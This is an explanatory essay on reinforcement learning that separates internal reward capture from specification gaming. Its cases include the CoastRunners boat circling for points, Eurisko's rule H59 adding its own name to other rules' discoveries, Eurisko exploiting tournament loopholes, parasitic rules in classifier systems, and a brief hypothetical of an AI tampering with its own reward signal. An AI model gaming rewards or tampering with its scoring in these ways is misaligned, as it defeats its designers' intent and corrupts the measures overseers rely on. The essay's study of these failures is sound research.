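# Internal reward capture by parts of a learning system, and specification gaming by the whole

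## What are the two failures, and how do they differ?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds systems that act, receive a score for the outcome, and adjust themselves so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely. Two failures of these systems look alike, because in both of them something benefits from the score without doing the work the score was meant to reward. In internal reward capture, a part inside the system grows stronger although it does nothing to earn the score. In specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, the whole system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Internal reward capture is a fault in how the system credits its parts, while specification gaming is a fault in the score itself, so fixing one does not fix the other.

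### A workshop with a shared bonus

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem repair bicycles in a workshop. The owner wants the bicycles to ride properly, but she has no time to ride each one, so she pays the team a bonus of 10 euros for each closed repair ticket. In one week Ana closes 18 tickets, Ben closes 12 and Cem closes none. The team earns 300 euros and splits it equally, 100 each. For every 100 euros a mechanic collects, the owner also adds an hour to that mechanic's working week.

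The workshop corresponds to a learning system. The 300 euros are the reward, R, the score the whole system receives from its environment or from a grader. Bicycles that ride properly are the intended result, V, which R measures imperfectly. Each mechanic is a part, meaning anything inside the system that learning can strengthen or weaken separately, such as a rule, a unit in a neural network, or one agent in a team. The 100 euros each mechanic takes home, and the extra hour that comes with it, are credit, the internal quantity by which learning strengthens or weakens a part. The equal split is the workshop's method of credit assignment, the procedure that turns the system's reward into credit for its parts.

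A part's contribution is a separate matter. It is the reward that the system gets with the part present, minus what it would get without that part:

contribution of part i = R(with i) − R(without i)

Without Ana, the team would close 12 tickets and earn 120 euros instead of 300, so Ana contributes 180. Ben contributes 120. Without Cem, the team would still earn 300, so Cem contributes nothing, yet he collects 100. He is a free rider, a part that receives credit for being present while others do the work.

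In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) argued that partnerships that share their output among the members are at a disadvantage in controlling free riding, and that controlling it takes an outside principal who can run a scheme whose payments do not add up to the output. Contributions, measured by removing one person at a time, do not have to add up to the output either. If a heavy cargo bike takes two people to lift, removing either one leaves the job undone, so each contributes 10 euros to a job that pays 10. If Ana or Ben could fix a puncture alone, removing one of them changes nothing, so both contributions are zero even though the job needs one of them. A contribution of zero is therefore weaker evidence of idleness than it looks, since the part may be a spare.

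### Minsky's question

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the owner's problem for programs that play games such as chess and checkers. A game ends with a clear result, but Minsky wrote that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Working out how to divide the credit for a win among those decisions is called the credit assignment problem.

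Minsky considered splitting credit equally, so that each decision in a task of a million decisions would get a millionth of the credit. He held that this works only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that such systems are weak problem solvers. His example was a learning program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long. Whenever a randomly generated program solved its exercise, such as computing the AND of two bits, the learning rule raised the chance that its individual instructions would appear again. An instruction that did nothing could thus gain along with the instructions that solved the exercise. The machine learned some extremely simple exercises, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have taken. A follow-up analysis attributed this partly to the search, which changed one instruction at a time. Minsky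 attributed it to credit assignment, because he thought the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together rather than to single instructions. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise judges that dividing a reward equally among a team of learning agents seldom makes sense.

Researchers now treat the two forms of Minsky's question as separate problems. One is about time, specifically which step earned the reward. A chess program that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw gets no feedback until the game ends, and the last move is unlikely to deserve all the credit. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which an agent makes a series of two-way choices and only the first determines whether it reaches the square with a reward of 1. The later choices are closer in time to the reward but don't affect it,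 so a learning rule that favours the most recent choices would reinforce the wrong ones.

The other form of credit assignment is working out which part earned the reward, and it arises at several scales. Pignatelli and colleagues set aside two examples as separate topics. One is structural credit assignment, which distributes credit or blame over the individual parameters of a neural network. The other is working out which agent in a team produced a good result. These are the same kind of problem, since parameters and agents are both parts of a larger system.

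*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with many agents, describes two agents, A and B, that collect resources on a grid. Each sees only part of the grid, and every resource collected adds +1 to their shared reward, R. A sees a resource and walks away from it just as B picks up another. Because the shared reward is positive, A's learning may reinforce the move away, although it hurt the team. In the terms of the workshop, A receives credit of +1 for a contribution of 0, because B would have collected its resource with or without A. If A had been next to its own resource and taken it, R would have been 2. The paper concludes that the error would not occur if the agents could estimate their individual contributions. A single error of this kind may just be bad luck, which later experience corrects. It becomes a failure of the system when the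 credit rule keeps making the same mistake in favour of the same part.

The word "credit" causes confusion. Pignatelli and colleagues found that researchers agree on an informal notion of credit but much less on its mathematics, and many authors use the word for an action's true influence on the outcome. In that sense, "unearned credit" is close to a contradiction. Internal reward capture only makes sense if we distinguish a part's credit, which is what the bookkeeping records, from its contribution, which is its actual effect on R.

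### Definitions, and the four cases

Three quantities are enough to tell the failures apart: the credit of a part, the measured reward R and the intended result V.

Internal reward capture occurs when a part of the system gets more credit than its contribution to R justifies. Cem is a clear example, because his hours grow each week while R stays at the level the other two produce. Any damage to R tends to come later, when the owner has given Cem hours that Ana could have used.

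Specification gaming occurs when the whole system raises R without achieving V. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down instead. In the workshop, Ana and Ben might notice that nobody test-rides a bicycle before its ticket closes. They could then close 60 tickets in a week without repairing anything, and the bonus would double to 600 euros.

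Capture is a mismatch between credit and R, and gaming is a mismatch between R and V. Either mismatch can occur without the other, which gives four cases.

| | R rises together with V | R rises without V |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit matches contribution** | Neither failure. Ana repairs 18 bicycles and receives 180 euros; Ben repairs 12 and receives 120; Cem receives nothing. | Specification gaming alone. Ana closes 40 tickets on bicycles she has not repaired and receives 400 euros; Ben closes 20 and receives 200; Cem receives nothing. |
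| **A part's credit exceeds its contribution** | Internal reward capture alone. Ana and Ben repair 30 bicycles; Cem does nothing and receives 100 euros. | Both failures. Ana and Ben close 60 tickets without repairing anything; Cem does nothing and receives 200 euros. |

The lower right cell is useful for thinking about repairs. If the owner pays each mechanic by contribution, which engineers call a difference reward, Cem loses his 200 euros, but Ana still makes 400 from bicycles that do not work. If the owner instead keeps the equal split and test-rides every bicycle before its ticket closes, the false tickets disappear, but Cem still collects a third of whatever the others earn.

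Rule H59 in Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s, is the classic example in the lower left cell, since it took credit for what other rules had achieved. Reward tampering, which Krakovna and colleagues discuss, belongs on the right-hand side, although it resembles capture in that something seizes the reward. In reward tampering, a system interferes with the mechanism that represents its objective. In their extreme hypothetical case, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value. The whole system's reward goes up with no gain in V, and every part that helped to bring this about contributed to R.

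### The boat that circled for points

The best-known case of specification gaming involves an agent that was primitive by present standards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress along the course, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

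The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally. The agent had increased R without increasing V, which in this case was finishing the race.

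The credit due to a part of this agent's network is the amount the score would fall without it. Set the average human score at 100, so that the agent scores 120. Suppose one part holds the boat in its turn, and without it the boat would run on down the course and score 90. That part contributes 30. Suppose another part times the approach, and without it the boat would reach the targets before they came back and score 50. That part contributes 70. The figures for the parts are invented, because OpenAI published the behaviour and the score but no measurements of the network's interior. There is little doubt that the real contributions were positive, though, because whatever kept the high-scoring loop going added to R. A learning rule that strengthened those parts was working correctly.

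A tendency to ram other boats may also have gained credit merely because it was active while the points came in, but the published account does not establish whether this happened. Without that tendency, the boat would still have circled, but with fewer collisions.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute behaviour of this kind to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm". In the boat's case they point to reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns every situation a value and rewards the agent only for the change in value as it moves. The gains and losses then cancel around a closed loop (exactly, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones), so circling earns nothing, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave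 new rewards on every lap.

The same authors argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designers wanted. Better credit assignment helps make an algorithm good, so it can also make gaming worse. OpenAI's suggested remedies at the time were to have the agent imitate human players, give it human feedback on its play, and have it learn what racing games are for from many similar games. These remedies change what the agent learns to pursue, but not how credit spreads among its parts.

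### Neither failure requires a motive

"Capture" describes where credit goes and doesn't imply that the part receiving it wants it. Geographers use the word the same way when they speak of river capture, in which one stream comes to carry another's water. The workshop example is misleading here because Cem is a person and may be shirking, and Holmstrom's theory also concerns people who respond to incentives. But Cem could equally be a willing worker to whose bench nobody brings any bicycles, and the equal split would still pay him 100 euros and add an hour to his week. Friedberg's idle instructions were lines of code and could not want anything.

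Names borrowed from human character can hide this. Kapoor describes the "lazy agent" problem, in which one member of a cooperating team becomes inactive, though not out of laziness. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration can disrupt that agent's performance, and learning then discourages the exploration.

Like capture, gaming doesn't require a motive. The boat's controller could repeat the movements that had raised its score without representing the race or the difference between winning and cheating. Gradient hacking is the further hypothesis that a trained model, or a circuit in it, acts so as to influence how training changes it. The definitions of capture and gaming don't depend on whether that hypothesis is true.

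## What did the self-crediting rule in Eurisko do?

Eurisko was a discovery program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived in 1976 and developed into the early 1980s. One of the rules it generated, H59, rose almost to the top of the program's rating scale by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. The program as a whole also won two national war-game tournaments with the help of loopholes in the game's rules. These two problems needed different fixes. Lenat locked part of the program's code to stop H59, and the tournament's organisers rewrote the game to deal with the loopholes.

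### How Eurisko kept its accounts

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier Lenat program that began with elementary set theory and progressed to arithmetic and prime numbers. AM relied on several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of any new concept. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM became less productive after its first 200 discoveries, and that its share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Its rules suited sets better than numbers. Lenat therefore designed Eurisko to revise its rules the same way it revised its concepts.

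To make this possible, he stored every concept, including every rule, as a unit, a record with named slots that the program could read and edit. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) shows the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game. The unit has two scores, each from 0 to 1000. Worth measures how useful energy guns are on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as ships carrying them lost simulated battles. MyWorth measures how useful the unit has been to Eurisko itself, and it fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons, with little result. Another slot, MyCreator, names whoever made the unit, either a person or one of the program's own rules.

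These records affected what Eurisko did next. Other things being equal, it ran rules with a higher Worth in preference to others. Lenat's (1981) log of a run on 20 March 1981 includes the code of a rule that gave each task it proposed a priority equal to the average of the rule's own Worth and the Worth of the concept concerned. If this was a plain mean, a rule with a Worth of 999 would give a task on a concept with a Worth of 500 a priority of about 750, while a rule with a Worth of 300 would give the same task a priority of 400.

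Tasks in the log also carry a list, headed CreditTo, of the rules that led to them. One rule used records of this kind to assign blame. It looked for creators whose new units had never found a use, and deleted any of these creators whose Worth had dropped to 175 or less.

Lenat made no distinction between ordinary rules and rules about rules, so any rule could examine and change others. This often helped remove bad ones. When a rule called H12 had succeeded many times, Eurisko tried to generalize it by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version passed its first, rough test of relevance much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than the original. Because the new version's record was accurate, Eurisko detected this, deleted it and wrote several further rules to prevent similar mistakes.

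### How H59 reached 999

Lenat tells the story of H59 in a single paragraph on page 90 of his paper. It was one of the first rules that Eurisko made, and its Worth quickly reached 999. He examined it with some excitement and could not at first see what made it so good. After watching it closely, he worked out what was happening:

1. Eurisko produced a new conjecture with a high worth.
2. H59 responded to the high worth by adding its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.
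3. The program's evaluation then treated H59 as a discoverer, and its Worth rose.

Lenat states the first two steps outright. He implies the third by calling the trick a way of "finessing" the evaluation mechanism.

He gives no figures for the climb, but invented ones show why it could be quick. Suppose that rules A, B and C start at 500 along with H59, and that each named discoverer of a valuable conjecture gains 50 points. A finds four such conjectures, and B and C find three each, so A ends on 700 and the other two on 650. H59 finds nothing but has its name on all ten, so it gains 500 points and reaches the top of the scale. If the named discoverers of a conjecture had to share the 50 points, H59 would still come first, with 750. A would end on only 600 and B and C on 575, because half the points for their discoveries would go to H59.

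Eurisko received no single outside score while it explored a subject such as mathematics, so the nearest thing to R is the combined worth of its discoveries. Without H59, the program would have made the same conjectures, with the same worth. The rule therefore contributed nothing, yet its credit was close to the maximum, which makes this a very pure case of internal reward capture.

H59 also benefited from adding its name only to good conjectures. A rule that added its name to everything would have been counted as partly responsible for the program's many worthless products, and the garbage-clearing rule in the 1981 log might have deleted it.

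None of this required a plan, whether or not H59 counts as an agent. Lenat doesn't report how the rule arose, but in the log Eurisko routinely makes blind changes to the relevant kind of code. In one task it copied a rule called H1 and, in the part that writes conjectures, replaced the name H1 with H1-2. In another it copied a unit and changed its Worth from 300 to 26. A similar change to code that recorded discoverers could have put the wrong name in the list, and the scoring would then have favoured the result.

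Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, writes that the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. In Lenat's own account, the rule acted on conjectures as they appeared. Lenat mentions discoverers but doesn't name the slot. The effect is the same in both accounts, but the exact code is unclear from them.

### Why Lenat locked part of the program

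Lenat found this kind of trick particularly difficult to prevent. He could have added a check that removed false names, but the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included the check. A rule could have gained from disabling it, just as H59 had gained from editing the credits. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

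Lenat doesn't describe what this level contained. The level conflicted with the design of a program that was supposed to improve itself, though perhaps little was lost. Lenat had stored Eurisko's control procedure as editable units so that the program could improve itself, but he reports that its attempts to modify its own control code always resulted in bugs.

Protection of this sort can stop a part from writing its own credit, but it can't ensure that the right part gets credit. For example, the energy gun's Worth fell without any tampering, because players could cheaply buy enough armour to stop its fire. But Eurisko drew the lesson that a weapon unable to hit at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought the lesson was correct but that the program had reached it by mistake, since range was not the gun's major problem. Protecting the scores would also leave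 unsolved the problems of the bucket brigade, an algorithm in which rules pass credit to the rules that set the stage for them.

On the same page, Lenat reports a second fault, which he considered even stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be removed. That rule was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first that Eurisko removed, which ended the problem. Lenat put this outcome down to luck. There is no sign that the rule gained any credit, so this wasn't reward capture, but like the first fault, it arose because rules could act on one another. Johnson mentions another type of faulty rule, which did little except trigger itself repeatedly. This wasted computing time, but it would be reward capture only if the rule's score had also risen.

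### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and had the program pit fleets against one another in simulation. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 battles. The program's fleet then won the national tournament in San Mateo, California, in July 1981, although Lenat had never played the game.

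Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5, which left 81 against 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had 1.

Some of the designs depended on quirks of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people aboard, which was still enough. The fleet also included a tiny ship that no reasonable enemy could hit. If Eurisko were losing, this ship could stay in the battle alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then restart. The opponent in the final surrendered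 when Lenat pointed this out.

The organisers banned such repairs and made other changes for 1982. Eurisko won again, this time with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won in 1983, so he withdrew it.

Whether this was specification gaming depends on whose intentions count as V, and Eurisko is probably best described as doing what Lenat wanted by gaming a specification written by others. Lenat wrote that "our goal was to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare". By that standard Eurisko raised R and achieved V, unlike OpenAI's racing boat, which scored points without finishing the race. By the intentions of the game's designers, Eurisko did game the rules. Their own computer analysis had convinced them that about 20 huge ships was the best fleet, and they had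 not foreseen the loopholes that Eurisko found. Eurisko's win would also have been specification gaming if Lenat had wanted ideas for real navies, since he thought few of its findings would apply there.

The parts of the program that helped to win deserved their credit much more than H59 did. After a simulated battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules, each of which could explain the result. It tested these rules against earlier battles. If more than one fit, it built new fleets that each followed one of the remaining rules and broke the others. This comes close to measuring each rule's contribution. A rule that only added its name to winning designs would have made no difference to how a fleet fought.

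About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat also went through the results himself, removing rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. If so, the win depended entirely on each of them, and the 60/40 split is his personal judgement about how to share the credit.

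### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for H59 is mainly Lenat's own account, and he had good reason to find the episode charming. Johnson's article draws on an interview with him, so it isn't independent confirmation. Lenat doesn't print the rule, or say how many conjectures it claimed credit for or whether the program's discoveries suffered while the rule was running.

Lenat also never gives a formula for updating Worth, which is central to the mechanism. He lists things that affected a unit's MyWorth, such as how little computing time it had wasted and how many interesting analogies Eurisko had built with it. But he doesn't explain how much a named discoverer gained, or whether several discoverers shared a fixed amount. He gives H59's score as its Worth, although by his own definitions a unit's usefulness to the program belongs in MyWorth. But the 1981 log shows one rule with a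 Worth of 700 and no MyWorth, so rules may have used a single score for both purposes.

The log gives the story some independent support because it was recorded as the program ran, not recalled later. It shows that Eurisko attached rules' names to their work, used creator records to decide what to delete, and gave rules with high scores more influence. This makes the episode quite believable, but it doesn't confirm that H59 used these mechanisms.

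Until recently, outsiders could not check Eurisko's code. Lenat said in later years that he had kept no copy, and White_Flame (2023) complains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat's papers avoided the technical details. White_Flame, a programmer interested in early AI, found the files in November 2023 by searching for file names that Lenat had given in his thesis. They were in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, later got Eurisko running with almost no changes, and explains in *EURISKO* how to compile and start it under a revived version of its original Lisp system.

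Neither programmer mentions H59, so the recovery has not confirmed or refuted the story. The recovered version may not be the one in which the rule appeared, since Lenat also ran Eurisko on Xerox machines and kept changing it. The rule's name is also puzzling, because machine-made copies in the 1981 log have names like H1-1, whereas H59 has a plain number like H61, H62 and H63, which Lenat and his colleagues added by hand for Traveller. With a working copy, someone could test the story directly by adding a rule that puts its own name on every high-scoring conjecture and seeing whether the rule's Worth climbs towards 999.

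## How did rules in classifier systems gain strength without earning reward?

In Eurisko, H59 rose by editing the list of discoverers. Classifier systems are rule-based learning programs that John Holland of the University of Michigan introduced in 1976. In these systems, a rule could gain strength without editing any records. If it posted a message that a successful rule accepted but didn't need, the system still credited it with supplying the message. Other rules became strong through good results in one situation and then caused mistakes in another. Researchers proposed several repairs between 1987 and 2020, and each works against some of these faults but not others.

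### How a classifier system works

Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* describes the standard design. Each rule, or classifier, has a condition, an action and a strength, which is its credit. The condition is a string of 0s, 1s and wildcards (#), so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. Rules respond to messages from the environment and to messages that other rules have posted on a shared list. An action can be a new message or an instruction to the outside world, such as "turn left".

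The bucket brigade is Holland's algorithm for updating these strengths. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, sets out the first four of these steps, and Bull describes the fifth:

1. The system compares the current messages with the condition of every rule.
2. Each matching rule makes a bid of c × r × s. Here s is the rule's strength, r is its specificity (higher if the condition has fewer wildcards), and c is a small constant such as 1/8. The highest bidders become active and post their messages.
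3. The system subtracts each winner's bid from its strength and adds the amount to the rules whose messages met the winner's condition. If several rules sent such messages, they get equal shares.
4. When the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment get equal shares of it.
5. From time to time, a genetic algorithm copies strong rules with random changes and puts the copies in place of other rules, usually weak ones.

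Holland compared each rule to a middleman who has to make a profit, but in the program a bid only subtracts from one number and adds to others.

The algorithm can credit early rules without keeping a record of long sequences. When a rule earns reward, its strength rises, so its next bid is larger and its suppliers gain strength. On the following repetition, their suppliers gain strength too. Credit takes about n repetitions to reach a rule that acts n steps before the reward.

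Holland suggested a shortcut for long plans, such as driving home. A general "going home" rule could stay active for the whole trip, receive a share of the reward on arrival, and pass more strength to the rule that started the plan the next time the plan was used. This speeds up learning, but the system strengthens the "going home" rule for being active at the right time, whether or not it affects the journey.

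The design could work in practice. Bull reports that in 1983 Goldberg trained a system of 60 rules to control a simulated gas pipeline, and that it controlled the pipeline effectively after about 1,000 simulated days.

### A free rider among three rules

Holland saw that a rule might "parasitize" a successful rule by sending it an acceptable message without preparing the environment for it. He argued that this would usually fail because the successful rule also has a condition about the environment. If that condition isn't met, the rule stays inactive and passes no strength back, but the parasite still loses the strength it bid. A parasite that starts with a strength of 500 and bids a tenth of its current strength each time will be down to 174 after ten failures and 61 after twenty.

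He then mentioned a "more interesting case", in which the parasite is active at the same time as a rule that does the preparation, but he left it aside. Three rules are enough to work through this case. Rule A turns a robot to face a door and posts a message. Rule B, which needs that message, opens the door, and this earns 100 units of reward per run. B also has a second condition that almost any message meets, including a "power on" message that the environment sends all the time. Rule P does nothing except post a message whenever A does, and P's message also meets B's second condition.

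The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Every rule bids a tenth of its strength.
- All three rules are active on every run, and B is the only one active when the reward arrives.
- A and P respond to messages from the environment, so no rule receives their bids.
- The "power on" message takes no share of B's bid, because the environment isn't a rule.

On each run, B loses a tenth of its strength and gains 100:

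new strength of B = s − 0.1s + 100

B's strength, s, stops changing when 0.1s = 100, so it settles at 1000 and B bids 100. A and P get 50 each, so their strengths settle where 0.1s = 50, at 500.

| Rule | Pays per run | Receives per run | Settles at | Reward lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| P | 50 | 50 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 1000 | 100 |

Without P, the "power on" message still meets B's loose condition, and B still earns 100. A then receives B's whole bid and settles at 1000. P therefore gets its strength through internal reward capture, all of it from A's credit. The starting strengths have little effect on the final ones, because each run closes a tenth of the gap between B's strength and 1000. Starting close to zero, B comes within 1 percent of its final value after 44 runs, and A and P follow a little later.

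The equal split gives P a share because the algorithm checks whether a message matches B's condition, but not whether B could have acted without that message.

Even with P, R stays at 100 until A has to compete with another rule. Suppose rule D can turn the robot towards a different door, with a reward of only 60. If D collects this reward alone, it settles at a strength of 600 and bids 60. A would bid 100 and win without P, but with P it bids only 50, so D wins and the system earns 60 per run instead of 100.

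Reproduction can make this worse. A and P are equally strong, so a genetic algorithm that chooses parents by strength is as likely to copy P as A. Each copy of P that posts a matching message takes an equal share of B's payment. If there were eight copies, they would split the payment ten ways with A and P, and A's strength would settle at 100.

Free riders can also take a share of the reward itself. If an idle rule Q were active alongside B, Holland's 1985 version would give each of them 50. Both would settle at a strength of 500, B's bid would fall to 50, and A and P would each drop to 250. In the version Bull describes, only the rule that produced the last output receives the reward, which would exclude Q but not P.

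This arithmetic shows that Holland's payment rule allows capture, but not how often learning would produce a rule like P.

### Credit from nothing

The three-rule example conserves credit, since each run brings in 100 units as reward and 100 units leave with the bids of A and P. But Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, object that Holland's system does not enforce conservation, so it can create money from nothing. Their description suggests that one way this happens is when the system replaces bankrupt rules with new ones that start with a fresh sum.

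Rules could also gain strength without earning reward in a version of ZCS, a simplified classifier system that Stewart Wilson published in 1994. *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995) describes this version. The rules behind the chosen action lose a fifth of their strength, while the rules from the previous step gain an amount based on the strongest action available, whether or not the system chose it. Suppose the chosen rules have a total strength of 100 and the rules behind the strongest available action have 1000. The chosen rules lose 20, but the previous ones gain 142, which is a fifth of 1000 times a discount factor of 0.71.

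This makes sense if strength is a forecast of reward, because one exploratory mistake shouldn't lower the rating of the good steps before it. It's riskier if strength works as money. If two rules with a strength of 1000 keep triggering each other, and each pays 100 and receives 110, both grow by 1 percent per cycle. At that rate, the rules would double in strength in about 70 cycles without earning any reward.

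### Rules that are strong on average and wrong in places

A rule can also earn its strength through reward, and that strength can then lead the system to use the rule where it does harm. Bull and Hurst (2002), in *ZCS Redux*, give an example with two equally frequent inputs and two actions.

| Input | Payoff for action 0 | Payoff for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 8 | 1000 |

The best policy is to choose action 0 on input 0 and action 1 on input 1, for an average reward of 2000. A general rule that always chooses action 0 averages (3000 + 8) / 2 = 1504, which becomes its strength. On input 1, it competes with the correct rule, whose strength is only 1000. If the general rule wins there, the system gets 8 instead of 1000. Adding it to the two correct rules therefore lowers the system's average from 2000 to 1504, a contribution of −496, despite its high strength. It isn't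 a free rider like P, because it does earn 3000 on input 0. But the rule has a single strength for both inputs, so credit earned on input 0 also helps it win on input 1.

Holland's bids offered some protection because they favour specific rules. Suppose the general rule is half as specific as the correct one, and c is 1/8. The correct rule bids 125 and the general rule bids 94, so the correct rule wins. This also keeps the general rule from losing strength by making a mistake, and Holland thought that systems would build useful hierarchies of defaults and exceptions in this way. But if the payoff were 5000 instead of 3000, the general rule would average 2504 and win with a bid of 157. ZCS doesn't use specificity in its choices.

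In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, Kovacs, Worthy and Spears call such rules the Achilles' heel of traditional classifier systems and show that whether they arise depends on the reward function. If the correct action always earned a reward of 1000 and the wrong one nothing, the general rule would average 500 and lose to both correct rules. Designers can sometimes set rewards this way when each decision stands alone. But in *Strength or Accuracy?*, Kovacs shows that correct actions have unequal values in any non-trivial task with several steps. For example, a correct step near the goal is often worth more than one far from it.

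Bull and Hurst tested fitness sharing, a partial remedy, with equations that tracked a population of 400 rules. Without sharing, the whole population in their first model became copies of the rule with the highest payoff, which chooses action 0 on input 0. Under fitness sharing, the rules that propose the chosen action divide its payoff. If 300 rules share a payoff of 3000 and 100 rules share a payoff of 1000, each rule gets 10, so rules for the higher-payoff input have no advantage. With sharing, the model kept correct rules for both inputs.

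This didn't always work. When Bull and Hurst raised the payoff of 8 to 800, the over-general rule became more common than either correct rule for input 1. A fuller model, which updated strengths gradually, solved the changed task at a learning rate of 0.2, even when nearly all the initial rules were general. At a rate of 0.8, which gives more weight to the latest payoff, the over-general rule stayed dominant on input 1. These models left out mutation and treated the population as infinitely large, so the exact threshold may not carry over to a real system. They do show that equal sharing can hold back over-general rules, although it also gives P its payoff.

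Cliff and Ross found that over-general rules could help ruin the performance of a system that had already learned its task. They placed a simulated animal in a winding corridor with food at one end. In corridors of more than 11 cells, the system did worse than a random walk during its worst periods. In one run with a 13-cell corridor, a collapse in performance began around trial 8,520 and lasted about 500 trials.

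The other cause was a shortage of credit far from the food. Credit falls to 0.71 of its value with each step away from the food, so in a corridor of 14 cells, rules beside the food receive about 85 times as much as rules at the far end. An animal that starts at the far end needs both sets of rules, but the genetic algorithm copies the strong ones and tends to delete the weak ones. If the last rule for a distant cell disappears, the system creates a new one with a random move, which has a one in eight chance of being right. The distant rule receives too little credit for its contribution, which is the reverse of capture. Cliff and Ross quote a 1989 review in which Wilson and Goldberg had already noted that early rules in a chain tend to be weaker however often the sequence repeats.

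In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, Liepins and colleagues (1989) got better results on simple mazes by combining the bucket brigade with other methods, including one that averages credit backwards over past steps. They describe their experiments as limited.

### Conservation of credit, and ownership of the world

In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed systems in which the total amount of credit could change only through external reward or consumption. Kwee and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, describe these systems as the first to enforce such a constraint. The agents in these systems bid for the right to act, and could also build other agents and transfer credit. Conserving credit prevents inflation, so the two rules in the closed loop could no longer grow together. It doesn't solve the problem with P, because the three-rule example already conserves credit. It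 also doesn't prevent theft, and Kwee and colleagues note that agents in one of Schmidhuber's designs could take money from others and use it in ways that didn't help the system.

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, added property rights. One agent at a time owns the world, and only the owner may act. At each step the agents bid for ownership, and the highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner. The new owner then acts, keeps any reward that follows, and receives the price that the next owner pays.

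P can no longer collect just by being present, because it must first buy the world. Suppose B bids 100 once A has turned the robot to the door. To win the auction, P has to bid more, say 101. P then changes nothing, so B bids 100 again and P sells at a loss of 1. The same happens at any price, provided B's bid depends only on the state of the world. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, finds more generally that new agents can enter the market only if they have a greater expected utility than their direct competitors.

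Ownership also limits over-general rules, but only where specialists compete with them. In the two-input task, suppose an over-general agent always chooses action 0 and bids 1100. If a specialist bids 2900 on input 0, the over-general agent wins only on input 1, where it pays 1100 for a reward of 8, and it soon runs out of money. Without the specialist, it makes 1900 on input 0 and loses 1092 on input 1, so it gains money overall while giving the wrong answer half the time.

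Baum tested the Hayek machine on Blocks World, a simulated task in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that the machine solved more complex Blocks World problems than any earlier learning algorithm. It learned to solve arbitrary Blocks World problems efficiently when it was given intermediate rewards and simple features.

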